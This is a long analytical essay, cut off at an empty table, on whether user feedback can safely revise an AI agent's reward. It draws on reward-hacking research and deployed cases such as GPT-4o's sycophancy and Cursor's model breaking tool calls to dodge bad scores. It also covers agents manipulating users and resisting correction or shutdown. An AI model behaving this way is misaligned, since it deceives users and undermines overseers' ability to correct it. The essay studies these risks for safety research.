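Medical regulators already have a working answer to a narrower version of this problem. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it significantly, which would make frequent retraining impractical. In 2022, Congress created an alternative that lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without asking again. The FDA issued final guidance on using these plans for AI in December 2024.

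The plan has to describe the specific changes the maker intends and include a protocol that covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users. It must also assess the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The changes can't alter the device's intended use.

A company might want to retrain its sepsis software every three months. Its plan could allow new weights but no new inputs, and require each retrained version to achieve an AUROC of at least 0.80 on a group of patients reserved for testing. If a version scored 0.79, hospitals would keep using the old one. The software could then keep learning from experience, while hospitals used only versions that had passed the test.

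Several of these conditions would be hard to meet for a general agent. The maker of sepsis software can list the software's changes in advance because it does one thing. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover strategies that nobody anticipated, which a developer can't list beforehand. The developer could instead set limits on what the agent may do, whatever it learns, and test every update against them.

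An agent that gives advice about health, money and work is also harder to test, because there is no single right answer to check it against. Whether a patient had sepsis, by contrast, becomes clear within about two weeks. Qi and colleagues recommend choosing measures to suit each setting, counting violations along the way as well as final results, and requiring an agent to pass before release. They list agents that change themselves as an open problem. For a learning agent, testers should also compare each update with the version originally authorised. If the test allows each monthly update to be one percentage point less safe than the last, the agent could lose 12 points in a year without failing.

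Waiting for tests would also lengthen the correction delay. If an agent's advice harms 100 people a day and testing delays the corrected version by two weeks, the advice harms another 1,400 people in that time. An emergency rule could let the developer switch off the harmful advice at once and require tests only for its replacement.

Developers would need to test the notes an agent saves as well as changes to its weights, even though a note about a user's allergies or working hours seems harmless. Notes on fixing software were enough to nearly halve the coding agent's refusals. With 10,000 users, every copy would need automatic tests. A few tests would be enough to find a large drop in refusals. If an agent complies with a fifth of harmful requests, a set of 20 such requests will catch it at least once about 99% of the time. The same set wouldn't have caught the customer-service agent, which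 had learned to give refunds to people who shouldn't get them, unless it included a request for a refund.

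## How users would revise the reward

When a test shows that an agent has learned to do harm, someone has to change the reward it learned from. Silver and Sutton's second safety claim is that users could help do this while the agent is running. Users would report how satisfied they were, and software would adjust the reward function in response. The paper describes the idea in two paragraphs without formulas, but in enough detail to write it out as an algorithm.

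### The two loops

Suppose the world supplies n measured signals, g₁ to gₙ, such as steps and hours of sleep. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

The inner loop holds the weights fixed and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can. The policy that results depends on the weights, so call it π(w):

π(w) = the policy with the highest expected total of R

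The outer loop changes the weights. If S(π) is the user's satisfaction with a policy π, the outer loop looks for

the weights w that make S(π(w)) as large as possible

A user who gives one rating a week could therefore steer an agent that takes thousands of actions in that week. The neural network that Silver and Sutton propose could combine the signals in more complicated ways, but the weighted sum is easier to follow.

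They don't specify how the outer loop should turn ratings into new weights. Researchers have a standard method for a related problem, which Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, write as two nested loops. A person compares two records of the agent's behaviour, A and B. The method assumes that the person prefers A with probability

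e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) is the total reward for A. The algorithm updates the policy several times, then updates the reward function once so that this formula fits people's choices better, and repeats. Under certain conditions, it gets close to a point where no small change to the reward function would help. A quite different reward function might still be better. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as much data, compared with eight times for the best earlier method.

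This outer loop looks for a reward function that predicts what people prefer, while Silver and Sutton's looks for one that leaves people satisfied. These goals may lead to different reward functions if the agent can change what satisfies people.

The paper also leaves open whose feedback counts and how often the outer loop runs. A fitness assistant that wakes the whole household at five in the morning may please its user, but the user's partner has no way to rate it. Daily ratings would favour whatever feels good by the end of the day, while yearly ratings would delay corrections for a long time.

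Ratings also depend on what people are used to. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, cites a 2017 finding that human trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current level. A user whose sleep rises from five hours to seven may be thrilled in the first month and indifferent by the sixth. An outer loop that treated the falling ratings as a sign of error would change weights that were working.

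A footnote in Silver and Sutton's paper describes the scheme another way, with human feedback as the agent's single overall reward and the weighted signals as something the agent builds for itself to help earn it. Byrnes doubts that this is exactly equivalent to the two loops. In the two-loop version, the agent pursues steps and sleep while a separate process changes the weights, whereas an agent rewarded by human feedback pursues good ratings and would have a direct reason to get them by any means that worked.

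### Trade-offs and exploits

Take a fitness assistant with two signals:

R = a × (thousands of steps a day) + b × (hours of sleep a night)

Sensible coaching gets the user to 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep, while overtraining gets the user to 20,000 steps and 5 hours. If the weights on thousands of steps (a) and hours of sleep (b) are both 1, overtraining scores 25 points and coaching scores 15. The exhausted user complains, and the outer loop raises b. When b reaches 7, coaching scores 57 and overtraining scores 55. Coaching scores higher whenever b is more than six times a.

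A user may have to complain several times before the agent changes its behaviour. Suppose the outer loop uses the preference formula above, and the user keeps reporting that they prefer coaching to overtraining. With a step size of 0.01, each early report lowers a by about 0.12 and raises b by about 0.02, and coaching scores higher only after the eighth report. An agent that always picked the higher-scoring plan would go on overtraining the user through the first seven complaints, and the user would see no sign that they were having any effect. A step size of 0.1 would be too large, because the first complaint would push the weight on steps below zero and the agent would then earn more reward when the user took fewer steps. Bahrpeyma lists as an unresolved problem how fast a reward can change without destabilising the learner.

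The agent may also find plans nobody anticipated. It could have the tracker attached to a paint shaker, so that the tracker records 30,000 steps while the user sleeps their usual 7 hours. Or it could have the user heavily sedated, which would produce 12 hours of sleep and no steps. Both exploits come from Byrnes, but the numbers here are invented.

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward if a = 1, b = 1 | Reward if a = 1, b = 7 |
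|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible coaching | 8 | 7 | 15 | 57 |
| Overtraining | 20 | 5 | 25 | 55 |
| Tracker on a shaker | 30 | 7 | 37 | 79 |
| Sedation | 0 | 12 | 12 | 84 |

The shaker scores 22a higher than coaching, so it ranks first whenever a is positive. Setting a to zero produces a tie, but then the agent has no reason to get the user moving. If an exploit scores at least as well as the intended behaviour on every signal, no set of positive weights can rank it lower.

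Sedation is different because coaching beats it on steps. With equal weights, sedation was the worst of the four plans, but raising b to stop the overtraining made it the best. Coaching beats sedation only when b is less than 1.6 times a, and beats overtraining only when b is more than 6 times a. No pair of positive weights meets both conditions, so coaching can't be the best plan, even without the shaker.

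This is a known limit of weighted sums. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) points out that fixed weights provably miss some of the possible trade-offs. It instead changes the weights throughout training, which in experiments with language models reached better trade-offs than fixed weights did, in fewer training steps. This method wouldn't fix the fitness assistant. If the weights swung back and forth every week, the agent could alternate between overtraining the user and sedating them. The user would probably end up in hospital, even though their averages of 10,000 steps and 8.5 hours of sleep a day would both be better than with coaching.

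A more flexible reward function helps with sedation. If sleep beyond 8 hours earns nothing, then with a = 1 and b = 7 coaching scores 57, sedation 56 and overtraining 55. This is a point in favour of Silver and Sutton's neural network. But the shaker still scores 79, and no function of these two signals can reliably exclude it. The agent could stop the shaker at exactly 8,000 steps, and any reward calculated from steps and sleep alone would then be the same as for coaching.

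The reward needs a new signal to exclude the shaker, perhaps from a pulse sensor in the watch. If steps count only while the watch detects a pulse, the shaker scores 49 and coaching wins.

The proposal allows the reward to change in response to user feedback. On the Google DeepMind podcast, Silver imagined a system that started with resting heart rate and later added anxiety, after the user told it that anxiety mattered too. This works when the user knows what is missing and can name it. A low satisfaction rating only shows that something is wrong, so the outer loop still has to find which measurement would identify the problem.

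### Whether any available reward is safe

Byrnes pictures the outer loop as a small learning system with two buttons, marked good and bad, that sets the weights on about a hundred measurements of the world. He isn't sure that this is what Silver and Sutton mean. He objects that every reward function those weights could produce would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, so it makes no difference how well the system chooses among them.

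The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but whether it is true depends on what the agent can do. When the fitness assistant's only options were coaching and overtraining, any weights with b more than six times a were safe, but no weights were safe once it could also arrange sedation. Each new harmful plan an agent discovers can shrink the set of safe weights but never expand it. A reward function that works well for a weak agent may therefore have no safe weights for a stronger one.

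Byrnes is pessimistic about powerful agents, but he accepts that adjusting rewards works now. Developers already train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to produce impressive and profitable agents for some time. He thinks it will stop working when an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prepare for it.

New signals and more flexible functions enlarge the set of possible rewards, so the premise might be true of a hundred weighted measurements but false of some richer scheme. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one. He argues that he can find an exploit for every proposal so far, and he offers to do the same for any reward function Silver writes down. He thinks a learned reward, such as Silver and Sutton's neural network, would change the form of the exploits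 without getting rid of them. His argument rests on examples, so it doesn't prove that every future design will fail. But Silver and Sutton have not specified a reward function that anyone could check for exploits.

Byrnes also doubts that designers can fix the reward by patching it. Someone tells an AI to maximise paperclips, sees that this would be a disaster, and adds a rule against causing human distress, but then thinks of a way around that rule too. He takes the pattern from a 2016 essay called *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When a patch rules out an agent's best plan, the agent moves to the best plan still allowed, which is often the old exploit with one detail changed. For instance, if the fitness assistant's reward counts steps only when the watch detects a pulse, the assistant can get a cousin who runs marathons to wear the watch. If the cousin takes 30,000 steps and sleeps 7 hours,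 the score returns to 79.

How serious this is depends on how much each patch rules out. A rule against paint shakers stops one trick, whereas a pulse check stops every trick in which nobody is wearing the watch. If patches are broad and new exploits are hard to find, the designers may be able to patch exploits faster than the agent finds them.

### Rewards that change during training

Researchers have begun to measure this race in language models. Developers often train a model with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model uses to mark each answer. The reward is the share of criteria met or a weighted sum of the marks. This research is the closest available test of a reward that changes as the agent finds exploits, although rubrics are used to judge text rather than measure consequences, and software usually revises them, not users.

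Fixed rubrics produce the same failure as the shaker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with the model it started from. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but nearly three points less concise and almost a point less accurate. Checking each criterion more rigorously reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the rubric omitted some kinds of failure. Similarly, a more accurate step counter in the fitness example wouldn't prevent sedation.

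*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger drop for a model giving medical consultations. Training on an additive reward raised the model's score for covering relevant content by five points and cut its score for appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half of where it had started. The model also wrote four times as much. The damage appeared only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training, so an outer loop with access only to the reward would have recorded an improvement.

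Revising the criteria during training can prevent this kind of decline. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on about 9,000 requests. At each step, a judging model compared the highest-scoring answer with a good reference answer that GPT-4.1 had written in advance. If the high score came from a loophole, the judge rewrote the criterion or added a new one. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the criterion required only "a script", so the model returned Python code. The judge added a criterion to exclude programming scripts.

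With a fixed rubric, the trained model's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 of 300 and then fell. Adding two general rules against gaming the rubric delayed the decline until about step 220. When the judge kept revising the criteria, the win rate was still rising at the end. This is good evidence that revising the criteria can limit gaming by a small model for a few hundred steps. It is much weaker evidence that revision would work on an agent that plans over months and is better at finding loopholes than the judge.

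How a new criterion is combined with the old ones also matters. When Li and colleagues averaged them, a model could break a rule and make up the lost points elsewhere. Results were better when breaking a rule reduced the whole reward to zero. Subtracting points would have the same weakness as averaging for the fitness assistant. A penalty of 10 points for an unworn watch would leave the shaker with 69, still ahead of coaching, and a faster shaker could make up for a larger penalty. Reducing the reward to zero would prevent this, but it would also make a mistaken rule more harmful. If the watch often failed to detect the pulse of a user with poor circulation, the agent would get no reward for helping that user to walk.

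Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when Li and colleagues used reference answers, but with 67.1% when they didn't. Without reference answers, the trained model also did worse on two of three sets of tests than one trained on an unrevised rubric, so poor revision can be worse than none. This is the study's most important result for Silver and Sutton's claim, because a person using a fitness assistant has nothing like a reference answer, since there is no record of how their year would have gone with an honest coach.

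*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes another system of this kind, built to write research reports. It proposes new criteria at every step, including negative ones for bad habits such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. To keep the list short, the software drops any added criterion on which all the sampled answers score the same. This saves computing but can weaken safety, because once a rule has worked and no answer breaks it, the rule no longer separates good answers from bad ones and the software may delete it. The copying could then return until the software proposed the rule again. That does little harm in a research report, but if the deleted rule were one against sedating users, a user who was then sedated might not get another chance to restore it.

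Researchers are also trying to make revision more systematic. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the criteria alongside the model that answers, because fixed criteria can become outdated as the answering model's behaviour changes. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. For an agent that can do permanent damage, repairing the reward in advance is better when possible.

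Bahrpeyma reviews methods that add signals to a reward and choose them by measured results. None of these methods comes with a proof that the best policy under the revised reward is still the best under the original objective, though Bahrpeyma notes that this may only reflect which methods the review covered. For Silver and Sutton, the original objective is the user's satisfaction, so they lack a proof that their inner loop serves their outer loop.

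### The case for revision

Silver and Sutton do not claim that revising the reward is guaranteed to work. In their paperclip example, one signal, the number of paperclips, conflicts with another, signs of human concern. If the reward function includes both signals, the conflict is a trade-off that can be settled by changing their weights.

The correction also has to arrive in time. Suppose a paperclip factory uses 1% of the world's steel when people first object, and its use doubles every month. An outer loop that responds in three months stops it at 8%, but by seven months the factory would be using all of it. On the podcast, the presenter Hannah Fry raised a case that allows even less time, an agent that lowers its user's resting heart rate to zero. Silver answered that the person could tell the system they were starting to feel uncomfortable. That would correct an agent that lowered the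 heart rate gradually, but not one that stopped the heart immediately.

The comparison with how people set goals for one another is stronger. Companies do run on imperfect targets. A manager who pays staff per sale may find them pushing bad contracts on customers, and can change the bonus before the firm collapses. But most staff wouldn't forge a signature to earn it, because they would feel ashamed or fear prison, so a badly designed bonus usually does limited harm before someone fixes it. An agent with no motive except its reward would have no such restraint, though an agent that began as a language model might have some.

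At a 2023 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that people needn't presume that letting AI systems set their own goals would be catastrophic, since humans with different goals find common ground. Byrnes, answering a similar argument in another of Sutton's talks, says that Europeans in the Americas could have profited from peaceful trade but profited more from conquest. They disagree about whether a much more powerful side would still gain most by cooperating. If Sutton is right, people might be safe even with a poorly chosen reward, but their safety would come from the balance of power rather than from users' ability to revise the reward.

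A commenter on Byrnes's post offers another defense of the proposal, arguing that developers may be unable to build extremely capable agents until they have largely solved reward hacking. Reinforcement learning produced superhuman players of games such as chess and Go, where the reward is very hard to hack. In open-ended work, agents with hackable rewards would learn to write papers that only look convincing and code that doesn't work. Progress would stall until someone fixed this, and developers could then use the same fix for safety. Models have become much more capable since that exchange in 2025, yet researchers in 2026 still find reward hacking in training, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. Companies will still plausibly fix any hacking that makes their products worse, because they have strong commercial reasons to do so.

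Byrnes replies that people can get capable agents without solving the problem. A person holds a reward button and presses it only when they are sure the work has succeeded. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, they can wait until the money is in the bank and investigators have checked how it got there. They don't need to understand the work, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes expects any general AI to manage that.

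The button is about as grounded as human feedback can be, and Byrnes thinks it would make agents very profitable. He compares it to supplying an addictive drug. The agent would do good work to get the next press, until it became able to seize the button. He also thinks the button would fail earlier for tasks whose results people can't check. His example is alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years, so an agent could earn the press with a persuasive but wrong argument.

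## What happened when deployed systems had their rewards revised

Companies have revised the rewards of learning systems for more than a decade, mostly in ranking systems, which choose the videos or posts people see. A ranking system scores each item by predicting how a user will respond, for instance by clicking or commenting, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. It learns from what users do, so its signals are what Silver and Sutton call grounded. Two newer cases involve language models that OpenAI and the coding-tool company Cursor trained partly on users' reactions.

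Most of the facts in the table come from the companies' own accounts. Those about Facebook come mainly from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed.

| System | Signal | Harm | Who noticed | Time to correction | Result of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Clicks | Misleading titles did well | Staff | Recognised in 2011, changed in 2012 | Views fell 20% at once |
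| YouTube | Watch time | Outlandish and offensive videos did well | Staff, outside critics | 4 years to a focus on satisfaction, 7 to demoting "borderline" videos | Recommended viewing of borderline videos fell 70% in the US |
| Facebook | Comments and reshares | Angry and false posts spread | Staff, surveyed users, a publisher, political parties | Over 2 years for health and civic posts, over 3 for a wider change | Less false content in early tests |
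| Facebook | Angry reactions | Misinformation and toxic posts spread | Staff | About 3 years | Less misinformation, no loss of activity |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs up and down, added to other signals | Flattery, support for rash decisions | Staff and users | 5 days | None: OpenAI restored the old version |
| Cursor | Users' reactions to code | Model broke its own tool calls to avoid bad scores | Not reported | Not reported | Broken calls counted as failures |
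| Cursor | Users' reactions to code | Model asked questions to avoid risky edits | Staff | Not reported | Rate of editing stabilised |

### From clicks to satisfaction

YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012. To explain why, it gives the example of someone searching for Wimbledon highlights in 2011, who might have clicked on a video that appeared to show the match and found a person in a bedroom talking about it. The change immediately reduced YouTube's views by a fifth, but the company kept it.

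Rewarding watch time made misleading titles less useful, but people also spend hours on videos they later regret. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said the measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In 2016, YouTube changed its recommendations to focus on satisfaction, which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

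The surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and YouTube counts the time they spent on it as valuable only if they give it four or five. Since most people don't answer, YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have rated the video. It holds back some answers from training to check the predictions. This system is close to the learned reward that Silver and Sutton propose, and it shows that a company can build one for a very large number of users.

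But a viewer can be satisfied with a harmful video. YouTube gives the example of someone who enjoys videos claiming the Earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw describe a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. YouTube therefore used trained evaluators to judge the quality of videos and channels, and built software to extend their judgements to the whole site. In 2019 it began demoting videos that this process classified as borderline, which produced the 70% fall in the table.

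Silver and Sutton would call these evaluations prejudgement. YouTube started with measured behaviour and later added human judgement to deal with harms its measurements had missed.

### What people engage with and what they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues directly measured the gap between behaviour and stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

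The researchers report differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings vary. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. Ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading these tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

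Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but liked ranked political tweets less than recent political tweets, by 0.18. Software that adjusted the reward to overall satisfaction would have recorded a small improvement, which would not have triggered a correction to the ranking of political tweets.

The researchers also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, so the ranking removed attacks on users but not on other people. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without narrowing its range of political views. A reward may therefore need to penalise harm to others even when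 the user doesn't object to it.

The re-ranking had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, and it might work better on a platform with millions of tweets. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. The main comparison is still good evidence, because each user rated both sets of tweets and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

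### Why Facebook took years

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal documents that the company also wanted to reverse a decline in comments and other activity. Under the new system, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. CNN reported that staff put the first version together in just over a month, although Facebook said that significant research had gone into it.

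The points did not depend on whether an interaction was friendly. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 30 points each, the shares and comments would be worth as much as 870,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did poorly.

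Some of the harm came from people adapting to the formula. Facebook's researchers reported in 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Two outside studies fit this account, with reservations. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Zaman, Couto and Garimella collected posts from the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They estimate that the political share of those posts was 15.5% higher in the first year than it would have been without the change, and 22.1% higher by the fourth, while the number of political posts stayed almost the same. They counted what the pages and groups published because they couldn't see what Facebook showed each person.

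*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) used Italian surveys with 26,558 responses. Before Facebook's change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the political centre. Afterwards, this share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who didn't. The difference appeared only from the third month. The surveys measured use of the internet rather than Facebook, so other websites may have contributed. Experiments on Facebook users before the 2020 US election found no significant effect on attitudes.

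Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. In the spring of 2020 the company reduced the weight on predicted comments and reshares further down the chain of sharing, but only for health and civic posts. When staff proposed extending this change, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to the employee who briefed him, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The extension therefore depended on its effect on MSI, the formula's own measure of meaningful interactions. Facebook announced a wider change for political posts in August 2021.

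The history of the angry emoji is even more relevant to Silver and Sutton's proposal, because the emoji was a direct signal of displeasure. From 2017, Facebook counted it as worth five likes, so an angry user saw more of whatever had made them angry. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use it to show that they disliked something. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, describe an early warning from a staff member that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. Data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the emoji's weight to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero in September of that year.

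Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before, despite fears that activity would drop. The relatively small number of angry reactions may help explain why it didn't. People clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have contributed about 2.1 billion points a week, compared with 63 billion from likes.

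Facebook also tried penalties. Its software could halve the score of a post it classified as harmful, which was enough to move an ordinary post with a few hundred points far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, as staff discovered in 2019, and some posts scored as much as a billion. Those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Commercial interest slowed these corrections, but it doesn't always work against safety. YouTube found that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Facebook's executives delayed because they feared losing engagement, but for the angry emoji, a test would have shown no loss. Commercial pressure continued after these revisions. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook's later demotion of news worked, and that the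 company ended the policy in January 2025. Stanford University (2026) quoted the researcher Ziv Epstein in August as saying that platforms still judge interest primarily by engagement, because it is easy to measure.

### When users' ratings were the fault

OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster. On April 24, 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

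A new signal can do this even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose an honest answer earns 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer earns 6 and 10. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but adding the ratings at half weight puts the flattering answer ahead, 11 points to 10.5.

By Sunday, April 27, three days after the release began, OpenAI's staff could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the old version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user metrics looked good.

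Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. It also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Software that adjusted rewards to please users would probably have made the same decision, and would then have had little reason to reverse it. But at Facebook, such software might have done better than the executives, since users were already reporting worse feeds in 2018. User satisfaction is therefore a good basis for correcting harms that users dislike, but relying on it can make things worse when the harm is pleasant.

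A thumbs-up given right after an answer usually comes before the advice has had any consequences. OpenAI's error was therefore mostly a failure of training on user approval, and it is weaker evidence about training on real-world outcomes.

### Exploits in a fast loop

Cursor's system comes closest to the continual learning that Silver and Sutton describe. Its model, Composer, writes and edits code for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must pass a set of tests before release. In live comparisons, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

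The model found at least two ways to exploit the reward. Composer calls tools to do things such as read files, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. A task with a 30% chance of success is then worth −0.4 points on average, so the model does better if the attempt is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

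The second exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the code the model wrote, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often right, but a quirk in the reward left the model without enough incentive to stop, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function.

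Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and each exploit works like a bug report. The argument is good when users notice the failure. It is weaker for the problem with clarifying questions, which staff caught by watching a statistic, and it fails for harms that users don't see. Code with a hidden security flaw could stay in a project for years and still count as a success.

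Cursor also had a strong commercial reason to fix both exploits, because they made its product worse for paying customers. Facebook had less commercial reason to fix its formula, because much of the damage was to political debate and didn't directly cost its customers money.

### Who noticed first

In the cases where the companies say who found the problem, people found it, often using data from the system. Software recorded the angry clicks and the falling rate of edits, but people had to decide that these were signs of harm, because the ranking systems and models had no objective that would have led them to do so.

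The earliest warnings at Facebook and OpenAI came from people who predicted harm or sensed that something was wrong before the company had measurements to support them. Silver and Sutton want to move away from this kind of prejudgement. Acting on it would have prevented much of the harm in these two cases, but both companies gave more weight to engagement or user ratings. Two cases chosen with hindsight can't show that staff are usually right, since companies also receive many warnings that come to nothing. Still, they suggest that human prejudgement should remain a reason to delay a release, even if it is no longer the main source of reward.

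The record probably also overstates how successful correction has been, because it includes only exploits that somebody noticed and because three of the four companies wrote much of the record about themselves.

### How the proposed agents would differ

Most of these systems had little freedom to act. A ranking system sorts items that other people made, and GPT-4o mainly answered messages. Composer can change files and run commands, but a programmer directs it and usually responds within an hour. Cursor expects the wait for a response to grow to several hours or more as agents take on longer tasks. Silver and Sutton's agents would pursue goals for months and could contact people or spend money.

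A bad change would also be harder to reverse. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because it had a saved copy and everyone used the same model. If a personal assistant had been learning about its user for a year, restoring last year's copy would erase everything useful it had learned since, and restoring last week's copy might keep the fault. Neither would recover money the assistant had already spent.

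Having many users helped these companies find faults in their rewards. Facebook's data scientists could compare millions of posts, and Cursor could see a change in the average rate of editing across all its users. If each user's feedback shaped a separate reward, a fault might affect one person without changing the averages. But if the developer allowed it, that person could correct the reward without waiting for an executive to accept a loss of engagement.

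The greatest difference is in planning. Composer learned to avoid bad scores on its current task, and Cursor's staff could still change the scoring whenever they liked. Facebook's ranking software could not foresee that staff would set the weight on anger to zero, and it had no way to stop them.

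## Why an agent may shape the people who adjust its reward

Unlike Facebook's ranking software, the kind of personal assistant Silver and Sutton describe would talk every day to the person whose feedback sets its reward. If certain remarks tend to come before better ratings, or before a switch to a reward that is easier to earn, training will reinforce those remarks just as it reinforces good advice.

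An agent has an incentive to do something if doing it would earn more reward than not doing it, regardless of what the agent intends. An agent has an incentive to influence users when their reactions affect its later reward and its horizon is long enough to include that reward. Silver and Sutton's proposal has both features by design.

### Three ways to gain

The agent could make its users easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits, and Alice would end up eating badly but truly satisfied.

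The agent could instead steer users towards a reward that is easier to earn, even if they remain as demanding as ever. Suppose a fitness assistant's user is choosing between training for a marathon, which would earn the assistant 3 points a day, and sleeping better, which would earn it 8. Talking the user out of the marathon annoys them, and the assistant loses 20 points once. The extra 5 points a day make up for that in four days, and after 90 days the assistant has 430 more points than if the user had chosen the marathon.

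Or the agent could prevent users from revising the reward at all, by hiding problems, avoiding feedback or making itself hard to switch off.

Which of these benefits the agent depends on details that Silver and Sutton leave open. If human feedback is the agent's only reward, as in their footnote, the agent gains directly from users who are easier to please. In the two-loop version, a user's satisfaction matters to the agent only because it changes the weights. Suppose the present weights give the agent 10 points a day, and a revision would give it 12 for behaving differently. An agent that counts future rewards as it will actually receive them gains from the revision and may try to bring it about. But an agent that scores the future by its present weights has a reason to prevent the revision, because afterward it would stop doing what those weights reward.

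### Choosing which parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out mathematically when an agent can steer the process that sets its reward. Three of the four authors were at DeepMind, where Silver also worked.

In one example, a child can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so it earns a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor earns 1. The result depends on what the child knows about the parents before asking.

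| What the child knows | Average reward from asking the mother | Average reward from asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
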